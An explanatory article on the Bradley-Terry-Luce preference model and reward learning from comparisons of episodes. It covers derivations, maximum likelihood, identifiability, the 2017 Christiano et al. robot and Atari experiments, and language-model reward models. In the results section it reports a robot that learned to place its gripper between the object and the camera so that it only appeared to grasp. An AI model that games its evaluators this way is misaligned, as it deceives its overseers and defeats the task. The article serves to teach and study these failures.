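# The Bradley-Terry-Luce model of trajectory preferences: inferring hidden rewards from comparisons of whole episodes

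## From hidden return to probability of preference

The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model uses the hidden scores of two items to calculate the probability that a judge will prefer one to the other. It was first used to rate chess players. Machine-learning researchers mostly use it in reverse, collecting choices between pairs of outputs and looking for scores that would explain them. When the items are episodes of behaviour, such as a robot's attempt at a task or one play of a video game, an episode's score is the sum of its rewards, one per step, and researchers want to infer those rewards too.

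### A thermostat and two episodes

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces the terms with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. The state sₜ is the temperature at step t. The action aₜ is to turn the heater on or off, and the policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The room's physics then determines the next state. The reward r(sₜ, aₜ) is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

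A trajectory τ, or episode, is the whole sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end. Its return G(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the way:

G(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1, in which case the return is a plain sum of the rewards. A good policy produces episodes with a high return on average.

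Suppose an episode lasts four steps and γ = 1. In τ1 the thermometer reads 66, 69, 71 and 70, so the return is 3. In τ2 it reads 66, 65, 67 and 69, and the return is 1. A person watches both runs, without any access to the rewards, and picks the better one. (Often the person watches only a segment, a stretch of a trajectory such as a short clip, and the partial return of the segment then takes the place of G.) The BTL rule for the answer is

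P(τ1 preferred to τ2) = σ(G(τ1) − G(τ2)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The S-shaped curve σ is the logistic function. Here the gap in returns is 2, and σ(2) = 1/(1 + 0.135) = 0.88. If two episodes had equal returns, the answers would split evenly, and with a gap of 5, fewer than one answer in a hundred would favor the worse episode. The inverse of the logistic function is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which converts the probability back to the gap. For example, ln(0.88/0.12) is 2, up to rounding.

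An older form of the same rule gives each item a positive strength w = e^G. The probability is then w1/(w1 + w2), which here is 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7) = 0.88, as before.

### Origins

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. People who compare the same two specimens on different occasions don't always choose the same one, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to estimate how far apart the specimens are on a scale. The more consistently people prefer one specimen, the greater the estimated distance between the two.

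The mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached the strength formula at almost the same time while looking for a way to rate chess players who had not all met each other equally often. Most citations date his paper to 1929, but Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, dates it a year earlier. Zermelo tried the method on the 1924 New York tournament, but almost nobody noticed. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, write that statisticians learned of the paper only in the mid-1960s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had independently published the same model in 1952. They advised experimenters to compare treatments by differences between the logarithms of their strengths (the passage is reproduced in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*). Reward learning now treats these logarithms as returns. In a 1959 monograph, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce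 derived the formula from an axiom about choice.

### Two derivations

Luce considered choices from menus of any size. Let p_T(i) be the probability that a person picks item i from the full menu T, and p_S(i) the probability of picking it from a shorter menu S. For a simple decision, he argued, it should make no difference whether the person picks from T directly or first narrows T down to S and then picks:

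p_T(i) = p_S(i) × (sum of p_T(k) over all k in S).

Under Luce's choice axiom, removing items from a menu rescales the remaining choice probabilities so that they sum to one, and leaves their ratios unchanged. Let w_i be p_T(i), the probability of choosing i from the full menu T, or any fixed multiple of it. For a menu of two items, the axiom gives p(i) = w_i/(w_i + w_j), which becomes σ(u_i − u_j) when w_i = e^(u_i). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) surveys some two dozen derivations and shows that the converse also holds, so strengths of this kind exist only if the axiom is satisfied.

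Luce's argument gives each item a score u. It does not support the further assumption that an episode's score equals its return, the sum of rewards over its steps. A labeller might instead judge clips by segment regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available.

The axiom has a well-known weakness. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus. If a blue bus is added, identical except for its colour, the axiom gives each option a probability of one third, although someone who ignores colour would still drive half the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, mention the problem and attribute the axiom's continued use to mathematical convenience. The problem does not arise when episodes are compared two at a time, but these comparisons do test another consequence of the axiom,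 that log-odds add along a chain. I. J. Good used this property as a starting point in 1955. If τ1 beats τ2 with log-odds 2, and τ2 beats a third episode τ3 with log-odds 1, then τ1 must beat τ3 with log-odds 3, or 95% of the time. If people choose τ1 over τ3 only 70% of the time, no assignment of scores will fit all three frequencies.

The other derivation starts inside the judge's head. Each viewing of an episode produces an impression V = G(τ) + ε, where ε is random noise, and the judge names the episode with the higher V. Let the two noise terms be independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The probability that V_i falls below x is then F_i(x) = exp(−w_i e^(−x)), with w_i = e^(G(τi)) as before. For τ1 to win, V1 must take some value x while V2 falls below it, so

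P(V1 > V2) = ∫ F_2(x) F_1′(x) dx = ∫ w1 e^(−x) exp(−(w1 + w2) e^(−x)) dx = w1/(w1 + w2).

The last step works because the integrand is w1/(w1 + w2) times a Gumbel density, and a density has area one.

One justification for Gumbel noise, which Hamilton and colleagues take from work of the 1960s, is that an impression may reflect the strongest of many small stimuli, and the maximum of many random quantities often tends to a Gumbel distribution. If the impression reflects the average of the stimuli instead, the noise is normal and the result is Thurstone's model. Its link function, the increasing function that turns a difference in return into a probability, is the normal curve rather than the logistic one.

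The distinction matters less than it may seem, because pairwise labels provide very little information about what goes on in the labeller. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, recalls that Luce had already tabulated his model's and Thurstone's predictions for pairs and found them virtually identical. Yellott also proved that other kinds of noise besides Gumbel lead to BTL when people compare two items at a time, but that only Gumbel noise does so once they also choose among three.

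The model does not specify whose noise it represents. Thurstone began with one observer whose judgments vary from one occasion to the next, then extended his law of comparative judgment to groups on the condition that no faction had prejudices of its own. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe annotators who each answer consistently but have different biases, so the only randomness is in which annotator gets the question. A preference frequency of 0.88 can therefore come from one person who chooses the same trajectory 88% of the time, or from a group in which 12% consistently prefer the other one.

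### Maximum likelihood

In practice nobody has the probabilities, only a pile of answers. Write τₙ⁺ for the episode that won the n-th comparison and τₙ⁻ for the one that lost. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole pile under a candidate reward r is a product of BTL probabilities, and its logarithm is the log-likelihood:

ℓ(r) = Σₙ ln σ(G(τₙ⁺) − G(τₙ⁻)), with both returns computed from r.

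The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward that maximizes ℓ, which makes the observed choices most probable. If 100 people compare the two thermostat runs and 88 pick τ1, then ℓ = 88 ln σ(d) + 12 ln σ(−d), where d is the unknown gap in return. The slope of this function is 88 − 100σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.88. So for a single pair, the MLE of the gap is the log-odds of the observed frequency, about 2 here, with a standard error of roughly 0.3.

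If all 100 had picked τ1, the slope would stay positive for every d and the estimate would go to infinity. Lester Ford found the general condition for a finite and unique MLE in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) describes it using a graph with an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten at least once. A finite and unique MLE exists exactly when the arrows lead, directly or through other items, from every item to every other. Linking all the items through comparisons is not enough, because if one group has won every comparison with another, the likelihood keeps rising as the distance between the groups grows.

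Collections of episodes almost never meet this condition. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model in language-model research. A public leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons between them, enough to estimate a separate score for each model. A typical dataset for training a reward model has N responses and N/2 comparisons. Each response appears only once, so every winner is unbeaten and separate scores can't be estimated. A reward model can still be fitted because all the items share one reward function, so evidence about one episode carries over to others with similar features. Even then, if a candidate reward ranks every pair in the data correctly, scaling it up always makes the data more probable, and the estimate can grow without limit. The usual fix is to penalize large rewards or put a prior distribution over them.

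### The inversion in three steps

Going from answers back to rewards involves three operations, and each can go wrong in its own way.

1. From choice frequencies to log-odds. This takes enough answers, and the closer a frequency lies to 0 or 1, the more it takes. An error of one percentage point moves the log-odds by 0.04 around a frequency of 0.50, but by 0.7 between 0.98 and 0.99.
2. From log-odds to differences in return. Here the arithmetic is trivial and everything rests on the assumptions: that the link is logistic, that the labeller judges by return, and that one reward function stands behind all the answers.
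3. From differences in return to per-step rewards. Every difference is an equation with many unknowns, and the question is whether the available episodes supply enough different equations.

Researchers who train language models usually stop before the third operation. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, the whole response to a prompt counts as a single action with a single score, so there are no steps to divide the score among.

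### What no number of answers can settle

Unlike Ford's condition, which concerns a finite set of answers, identifiability concerns an unlimited one. Fang and colleagues define a BTL model as identifiable if no two different sets of scores give the same probability for every comparison. The plain model is never identifiable by this definition, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores, and hence the probabilities, unchanged. Analysts fix this by convention, either setting one item's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. Wu and colleagues recommend the second option because it minimises the total variance of the estimates.

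Adding a constant c to the reward of every step is undetectable from comparisons only when the episodes have equal length. The change raises the return of every four-step episode by 4c, so the differences in return between them stay the same. It raises the return of a six-step episode by 6c, which shifts the difference between that episode and a four-step one by 2c, and choices between the two would reveal this shift.

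The other ambiguity concerns scale. If b measures the size of the labeller's noise, the rule becomes σ((G(τ1) − G(τ2))/b). Doubling both b and all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a labeller who cares half as much from one who is twice as noisy. The usual convention is to set b = 1 and, as Sun and colleagues put it, absorb the noise into the utilities; Thurstone likewise took the spread of one specimen as his unit. A fitted return is therefore measured in units of the labeller's noise. If two labellers value the thermostat runs identically, but one has b = 1 and the other b = 2, the first picks τ1 88% of the time and the second 73%. A fit to the second labeller's choices then puts the gap in return at 1 instead of 2.

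This does not affect which policy has the highest expected return, because multiplying the reward by a positive factor leaves the order of policies unchanged. It does matter when the objective includes another term. The usual objective for language models subtracts from the reward a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. Halving the scale of the reward then has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer who switches to noisier labellers in effect strengthens the penalty.

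### One answer, many steps

Return to the third operation and assume, generously, that the gap between the two thermostat runs is exactly 2, and that reward depends on temperature alone. Both runs pass through 66 and 69 degrees, so those rewards cancel. What remains is

r(71) + r(70) − r(65) − r(67) = 2.

The true reward satisfies this, with 1 for each of the first two terms and 0 for the others. So would a reward of 2 at exactly 70 degrees or a penalty of 2 at 65 degrees, with 0 everywhere else in each case. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the labeller likes warmth or dislikes cold, and we learn nothing about 66 or 69 degrees.

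A single answer provides one bit of information, far less than the exact gap would. If all rewards start at zero and one person prefers τ1, the slope of the log-likelihood is +0.5 for r(70) and r(71), and −0.5 for r(65) and r(67). The slopes are equal in size because the answer doesn't indicate that any one of the four rewards mattered more than the others.

Thurstone also compared the number of equations with the number of unknowns for his own scales. In the general form of his law, five specimens give ten pairs and therefore ten equations, with nine unknowns. With fewer than five specimens, the problem has no solution. A thermostat task with one dial and one switch has 20 unknown rewards if the thermostat can meet 20 different temperatures. When all episodes have the same length, comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward, so at least 19 independent equations are needed.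 At 100 answers per equation, that requires at least 1,900 answers.

Longer episodes make individual step rewards harder to infer. Suppose an analyst starts with independent and equally uncertain normal guesses about the m step rewards that do not cancel. Learning the exact difference in return reduces the variance of each guess by a fraction 1/m, which is 1/4 in the thermostat example and 1/2,000 for two 1,000-step episodes with no shared or repeated states. A yes-or-no answer reduces it by less. Shorter clips help because each equation has fewer unknowns. It also helps if the same states recur in different combinations, because the equations then overlap and can be solved together. Even so, some transfers of reward between steps, such as potential shaping, can remain undetectable however many pairs people compare.

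## Fitting per-step rewards to clip comparisons: the 2017 robot and Atari experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the true reward. They asked people to compare pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and fitted a neural network to produce per-step rewards that would explain the answers. One answer gives little information about any single step, but a few hundred to a few thousand were enough to train the agents.

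Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but on small problems and usually with rewards built from hand-chosen features. Some had asked people to compare whole trajectories. By switching to short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time. Lambert treats their 2017 paper as the primary reference for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

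### The training loop

Three processes run in parallel. The policy, also a neural network, acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward. A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's trajectories and shows them to a person, who can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The reward network trains on the accumulated answers, and the policy continues training on the updated rewards.

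The reward network takes one observation and action (in Atari, the last four frames) and outputs a number r̂. To predict an answer, the program adds up r̂ over each clip, which gives two estimated partial returns Ĝ(τ1) and Ĝ(τ2), and applies the BTL rule:

P̂ = σ(Ĝ(τ1) − Ĝ(τ2))

The network then minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ ln P̂ + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P̂)]

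Here μ is 1 if the person chose τ1, 0 if they chose τ2 and ½ for a tie. The program discards the "can't tell" answers. Without ties, this loss is the negative log-likelihood, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation.

Suppose the network gives 0.10 to each of the 25 steps in one Atari clip and 0.06 to each step in the other. The partial returns are 2.5 and 1.5, and P̂ = σ(1) = 0.73. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. The loss is 1.31 if they prefer the second and 0.81 if they call it a tie. When they prefer the first clip, the loss pushes each of its 25 rewards up and each reward in the other clip down, all with a gradient of magnitude 0.27.

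The sum over a clip has no discount, which assumes that people don't care when in the clip something happens. But the policy maximised a discounted return, with γ = 0.99 in Atari and 0.995 for the robots. The instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, encouraged contractors to judge by partial return. People might judge differently without such instructions.

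### Adjustments to the bare model

Under the BTL rule, mistakes are vanishingly rare when the gap in return is large, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability from P̂ to 0.9 P̂ + 0.05 and keeps it between 0.05 and 0.95. This limits the loss from a single slip to at most 3, whereas under the unmodified rule a slip on a pair with a predicted gap of 10 would produce a loss of 10 and strongly affect the network's training.

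The program penalised large weights to stop the reward network from fitting the answers too closely. It adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

The program trained three reward networks, each on its own random resample of people's comparisons. It normalised their outputs separately and averaged them. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, it drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict the winner of each pair, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

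Normalisation gave the rewards a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. The mean could be set to any value because the clips in a pair had equal length, so adding a constant to every reward changed both totals by the same amount. The standard deviation mattered because the training algorithm adds a small bonus for varied actions, which has more influence when the rewards are smaller.

The choice of mean for the predicted rewards is harmless only if every episode has the same length. Many robot simulators end the episode when the robot falls over. If the predicted rewards happened to be positive, an agent would learn to stay upright without any help from the labels, because longer episodes collect more reward. Christiano and colleagues replaced such endings with penalties that the agent had to learn about from comparisons. In Atari, they withheld the signals for a lost life and the end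 of a game. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, has a warning about this titled "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful".

The experimenters also covered the score with a black patch in all seven Atari games, since a network could have learned the reward from it. They dropped the robots' usual penalty for large torques because a person watching a video can't see torque.

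### Results against the true reward

The experiments covered eight robot tasks, such as making a two-legged walker move to the right, and seven Atari games.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Human labels per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Labels on random behaviour at the start | a quarter of the total | 500 |
| Standard deviation of the normalised reward | 1 | 0.05 |

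Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on the true reward and others on synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. The program made no errors, so its choices did not follow the BTL model. Good results with synthetic labels therefore show that the method can work without logistic noise, but they are no evidence that people's errors are logistic.

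On the robot tasks, training on 700 synthetic labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, and training on 1,400 worked slightly better than the true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as synthetic ones, except on Ant, a four-legged robot. There, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an upright robot. Each human result comes from a single run, whereas the synthetic results are averages of five runs.

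The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they got near that level more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved but never reached it. Human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The Qbert agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human labels beat those trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress toward overtaking. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the failures more bluntly than the original paper did, writing that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and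 Breakout.

The team also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time and 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and gave a less elegant flip. The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This happened because the network was fitted to the raters' answers, which were based on how the grasp looked.

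### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels, to find out which parts mattered. Performance suffered most when they collected all the labels at the start of training. As the policy improved, it reached situations that no label covered, and the network's reward predictions there could be badly wrong. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. Choosing pairs by disagreement helped less, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

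Another test replaced comparisons with each clip's true total reward, which carries more information, and trained the network to predict that number directly. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to fit. In Atari, where the training set-up reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

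Comparing single frames instead of clips also gave much worse results for the same number of comparisons, even though counting unknowns would suggest that one-step clips are ideal, since they leave no credit to divide among steps. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. People needed some time just to understand what was happening, and after that the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team chose the shortest clips for which the time was still proportional to length.

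### Dividing the credit

The labels did not show how much each step contributed to a clip's appeal, so this had to be inferred in training. The network applies the same function to every step and tends to give similar rewards to similar observations. In Pong, frames of an ordinary rally appear in both winning and losing clips, so the training updates that raise and lower their rewards roughly cancel. Frames with the ball behind the opponent's paddle appear mostly in winning clips, so their rewards rise.

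Fitting the network to clip comparisons also raises the rewards of frames that usually come just before a point, because they tend to share a clip with it. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this explains why the robots trained on 1,400 labels outperformed those trained on the true reward. They thought the network had given positive rewards to behaviour that usually leads to high reward, which helps an agent learn faster by giving it an earlier signal. A policy can therefore do well when trained on rewards that differ from the true ones at individual steps, so high game scores don't show that the network has recovered r.

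In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the per-step rewards that a summed-reward network had learned for a robot closing a box. The learned rewards were almost flat within each clip, while the true reward was not. The loss pushes two clips apart less strongly as the better one's sum pulls ahead. Its gradient with respect to the gap between the sums has size 0.5 at a gap of zero, 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so they overstate the effect when they argue that the loss stops separating the clips once the better one has the higher sum. But the gradient depends only on the sums, so a flat spread of reward within a clip fits the comparison as well as any other spread with the same sum. When they weighted each step by its similarity to a single expert demonstration, which supplied information about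 individual steps that the comparisons lacked, success at closing the box rose from 1.6% to 46.8% with 100 labels.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, measured how much worse policies do when they rely on the network's division of a clip's total into step scores. They trained networks on clip comparisons in the usual summed form, but summed advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average) instead of reward. Using the same networks, they then trained some policies on step scores and others only on clip totals. Across ten robot tasks, the first group succeeded on 63% to 67% of attempts and the second on 78%. Step scores did worse as clips got longer, with most of the drop occurring by about 16 steps. The data somewhat favoured clip totals, because each clip came from a policy of roughly constant skill. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that step scores would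 probably have done better if good and bad actions had alternated within clips.

Comparing whole trajectories instead of clips leaves the network even more to infer about how reward is divided among the steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), whose experiments compare full trajectories, suggests that this problem may have caused noise in its results.

### Current uses

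The summed network is still used for control tasks. *VaDar* (2026) calls it the most popular data-driven way to get per-step rewards when the true ones are unavailable, but warns that it is hard to assign consistent values over very long tasks.

Language-model developers kept the Bradley-Terry formula but score the whole response once instead of summing per-step rewards. Their reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single score. The loss is −ln σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other). The network also produces outputs at the earlier tokens, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that standard practice is to discard them. The datasets have also grown. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for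 ChatGPT, was trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

Preference training is now one stage among several. *Rufus-Air* (2026) presents an open recipe for training a language model after its initial training on text. The recipe's RLHF stage takes its rewards from a ready-made BTL model and subtracts a penalty for length. The paper cautions that the scores are unbounded and noisy, and that a higher score does not always mean a better response. Other stages use rewards from automatic checks, such as running a program's tests.

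Those checks give software agents very little to learn from when a task is hard. An agent may spend 40 steps searching, editing and testing, and then receive a 1 if its final patch passes and a 0 if it fails. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so if all eight fail, they learn nothing. In work from October, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, had the model compare its own failed attempts in pairs. As judge, the model sees a condensed record of each attempt along with a reference solution, which it does not have when acting. It names the better attempt and rates the strength of its preference, α, from 1 to 3. A weighted BTL fit then gives each trajectory one score s by minimising

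−Σ α ln σ(s⁺ − s⁻) + (λ/2) Σ s²

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the winner and loser in each comparison. Eight attempts get about 20 comparisons, few enough that one attempt may win all of its own. The last term, a penalty with weight λ, keeps its score finite. *DSArena* (2026) uses nearly the same fit on human votes, to rank data-science agents rather than train them.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues standardise the scores within each group of failed attempts before using them as reward bonuses. They set scores near the average to zero and squeeze the rest into the range from −0.15 to 0.15, so a failed attempt always receives less reward than one that passes. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, this raised the average success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1% to 34.7%. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 35.5%, a gain smaller than the variation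 between the baseline's evaluation runs. Random bonuses of the same size did not help, which suggests that the rankings themselves were useful. The comparisons added about 20% to the training time. Each bonus applies to an entire attempt, so the method does not identify which search or edit was responsible for it.

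## Rewards that unlimited comparisons cannot tell apart

A reward network can assign the wrong rewards to individual steps simply because it was trained on too few comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines what remains uncertain when comparisons are unlimited. It assumes that the labeller follows the BTL rule exactly and judges every pair infinitely often, so the learner knows every choice probability without error. Even then, some reward functions give identical probabilities for every pair, so no algorithm can use the comparisons to tell them apart.

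One approach is to group together all the rewards that would produce the same data. A learner can at most find out which group contains the true reward. Whether that is enough depends on what the reward is for. If every reward in the group has the same best policy, a developer who only wants that policy can use any of them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also groups rewards this way and then considers whether knowing the group is enough, but for labellers who weigh several objectives at once.

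The theorems cover tasks with finitely many states and actions and a known discount γ below 1. The reward r(s, a, s′) may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. When a task ends, the agent enters a terminal state and stays there forever with reward 0, so every episode is formally endless.

### Moving reward along a route

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent can get from the start to the exit through room A or room B. The agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving A and 5 for entering B. In the last column of the table, the reward for leaving A comes one step earlier.

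| Step | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0 | 9 |
| A to exit | 10 | 0 |
| Start to B | 5 | 5 |
| B to exit | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward, the route through A returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the altered reward, it returns 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. The route through B returns 5 in both cases. A BTL labeller therefore picks the route through A with probability σ(4) = 0.98 under either reward. Someone who sees only these choices cannot tell whether the labeller values entering A or leaving it.

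This is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ(A) = 10 and all other potentials are 0. The potential adds 9 to the agent's reward on entering A and subtracts 10 one step later. At a discount of 0.9, the later 10 is worth 9 on entry, so the two changes cancel.

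Over a whole episode, every potential except the starting state's cancels, because each step adds the potential of the state it enters and subtracts that of the state it leaves. The new return is therefore G(τ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If the start also had a potential of 2, the two routes would return 7 and 3 instead of 9 and 5, and the gap would still be 4. Terminal states must have a potential of 0, because their reward is 0 by definition.

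A bonus can change which trajectory is better if no later deduction cancels it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can do this.

### Whole episodes and fragments

Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited BTL comparisons of whole episodes determine the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. The other is any change to the reward of an unreachable transition, meaning a step that cannot occur in any episode from a starting state.

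The proof takes any episode as a reference. The log-odds of every other episode against it equal the difference in return, so comparisons determine all the returns up to one shared constant. Suppose two rewards r and r′ agree on every return apart from such a constant. Episodes that reach a state s by the same path differ only in how they continue from s, so r and r′ must disagree by the same amount, Φ(s), about the return of every continuation. Comparing this disagreement before and after the first step of a continuation gives r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping formula.

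Even if the learner knew the exact return of every episode, nearly the same ambiguity would remain. The only difference would be that the potential at the starting states has to be 0. Unlimited BTL choices therefore give the learner the same information about the reward as numerical scores, except for one constant.

The potentials of the starting states must be equal because people compare episodes with different starts. If both episodes in a pair always began in the same state, each starting state could have its own potential without changing any choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a related point to prove that comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, while a demonstration of the best behaviour implies only that it beats the alternatives from the same start.

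Comparisons of episode fragments reveal more about the reward than comparisons of whole episodes. A labeller who saw only the first step of each route above would prefer B under the original reward, where that step gives 0 on A and 5 on B, and A under the altered one, where it gives 9 on A and 5 on B. Skalse and colleagues proved that BTL comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, including those that cannot be reached from a starting state.

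Skalse and colleagues' proof compares a one-step fragment with an empty one, whose return is 0, so the log-odds equal the reward of that step. But it would be strange to ask a person whether a clip is better than no clip, and real experiments usually pair clips of equal length, so the theorem doesn't fully apply to them. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on fragment length to future work. Both theorems also assume that the labeller's noise level, and with it the scale of the reward, is known.

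### Why noise helps

The size of the gap between two returns can be inferred from how often a BTL labeller errs, which is in 1.8% of comparisons when the gap is 4 and in 12% when it is 2. A labeller who never errs picks the higher return every time, whether the comparison is 9 against 5 or 500 against 5. Those answers contain ordinal information (which episode is better) but no cardinal information (how the sizes of the gaps compare).

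Noiseless comparisons never reveal the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward leaves every ranking unchanged. How much more is lost depends on the task. Skalse and colleagues proved that if two reward functions rank all fragments the same way, they also rank all possible steps the same way and give zero reward to the same steps. Sometimes the order of fragments determines everything except scale. For example, in a task with one state, two actions with rewards of 1 and 1.9, and γ = 0.9, taking the first action twice returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second action once. A labeller who is indifferent between these fragments reveals that the second reward is 1.9 times the first.

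Researchers only partly know which changes to a reward are undetectable from noiseless comparisons of whole episodes. Potential shaping with equal starting potentials, rescaling, and changes to unreachable transitions are all undetectable. Skalse and colleagues show that in some tasks further changes are undetectable too, but they don't have a complete list.

### A gamble that noiseless labels cannot settle

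*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a small task in which the best action depends on the missing information. The agent chooses once between a safe and a risky action, and then the episode ends. The safe action gives a reward of 0, while the risky action is equally likely to give a positive reward or a reward of −10. If the positive reward is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if it is 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe action.

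A noiseless labeller who compares outcomes prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win has a reward of 11 or 9. The labels are the same in both cases, so even with an unlimited supply of them the learner cannot determine whether to gamble.

With BTL labels, a learner could in principle tell the two cases apart by counting the labeller's mistakes. The labeller mistakenly picks the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win pays 11, and about once in 8,100 if it pays 9. In both cases, the labeller mistakenly picks the loss over the safe result about once in 22,000 comparisons. The gamble is worth taking exactly when the first kind of mistake is rarer than the second.

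A person would have to answer a great many questions before the counts were reliable. The job would be easier with a labeller ten times as noisy, who would pick the safe result over the win 25% of the time in one case and 29% in the other. A few hundred answers can begin to distinguish those two rates.

Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise an "undesirable crutch". Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a labeller makes a mistake in 5% of comparisons regardless of the gap between the two trajectories, the errors contain no information about the size of that gap, and the learner has only ordinal data.

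Smaller departures from the model can be just as damaging when errors are rare. With the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the safe result beats a win with a reward of 11 in 5.0015% of comparisons and a win with a reward of 9 in 5.0111%. Suppose the win has a true reward of 9 and an analyst assumes that 10.02% of answers are random instead of 10%. The analyst will then estimate the win's reward at about 11.3 and recommend the gamble.

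Knox and colleagues also studied the problem in small grid worlds. Each step gave a reward of −1, a safe cell ended the episode with a reward of 50, and a risky cell ended it with a win or a loss with equal probability. They generated 3,000 labels per grid from partial returns, fitted a reward with the BTL model and checked whether the resulting policy was close to optimal.

- When a win paid 1,000 and a loss cost 50, the agent should have gambled. None of the ten grids produced a near-optimal policy, with noisy labels or with noiseless ones.
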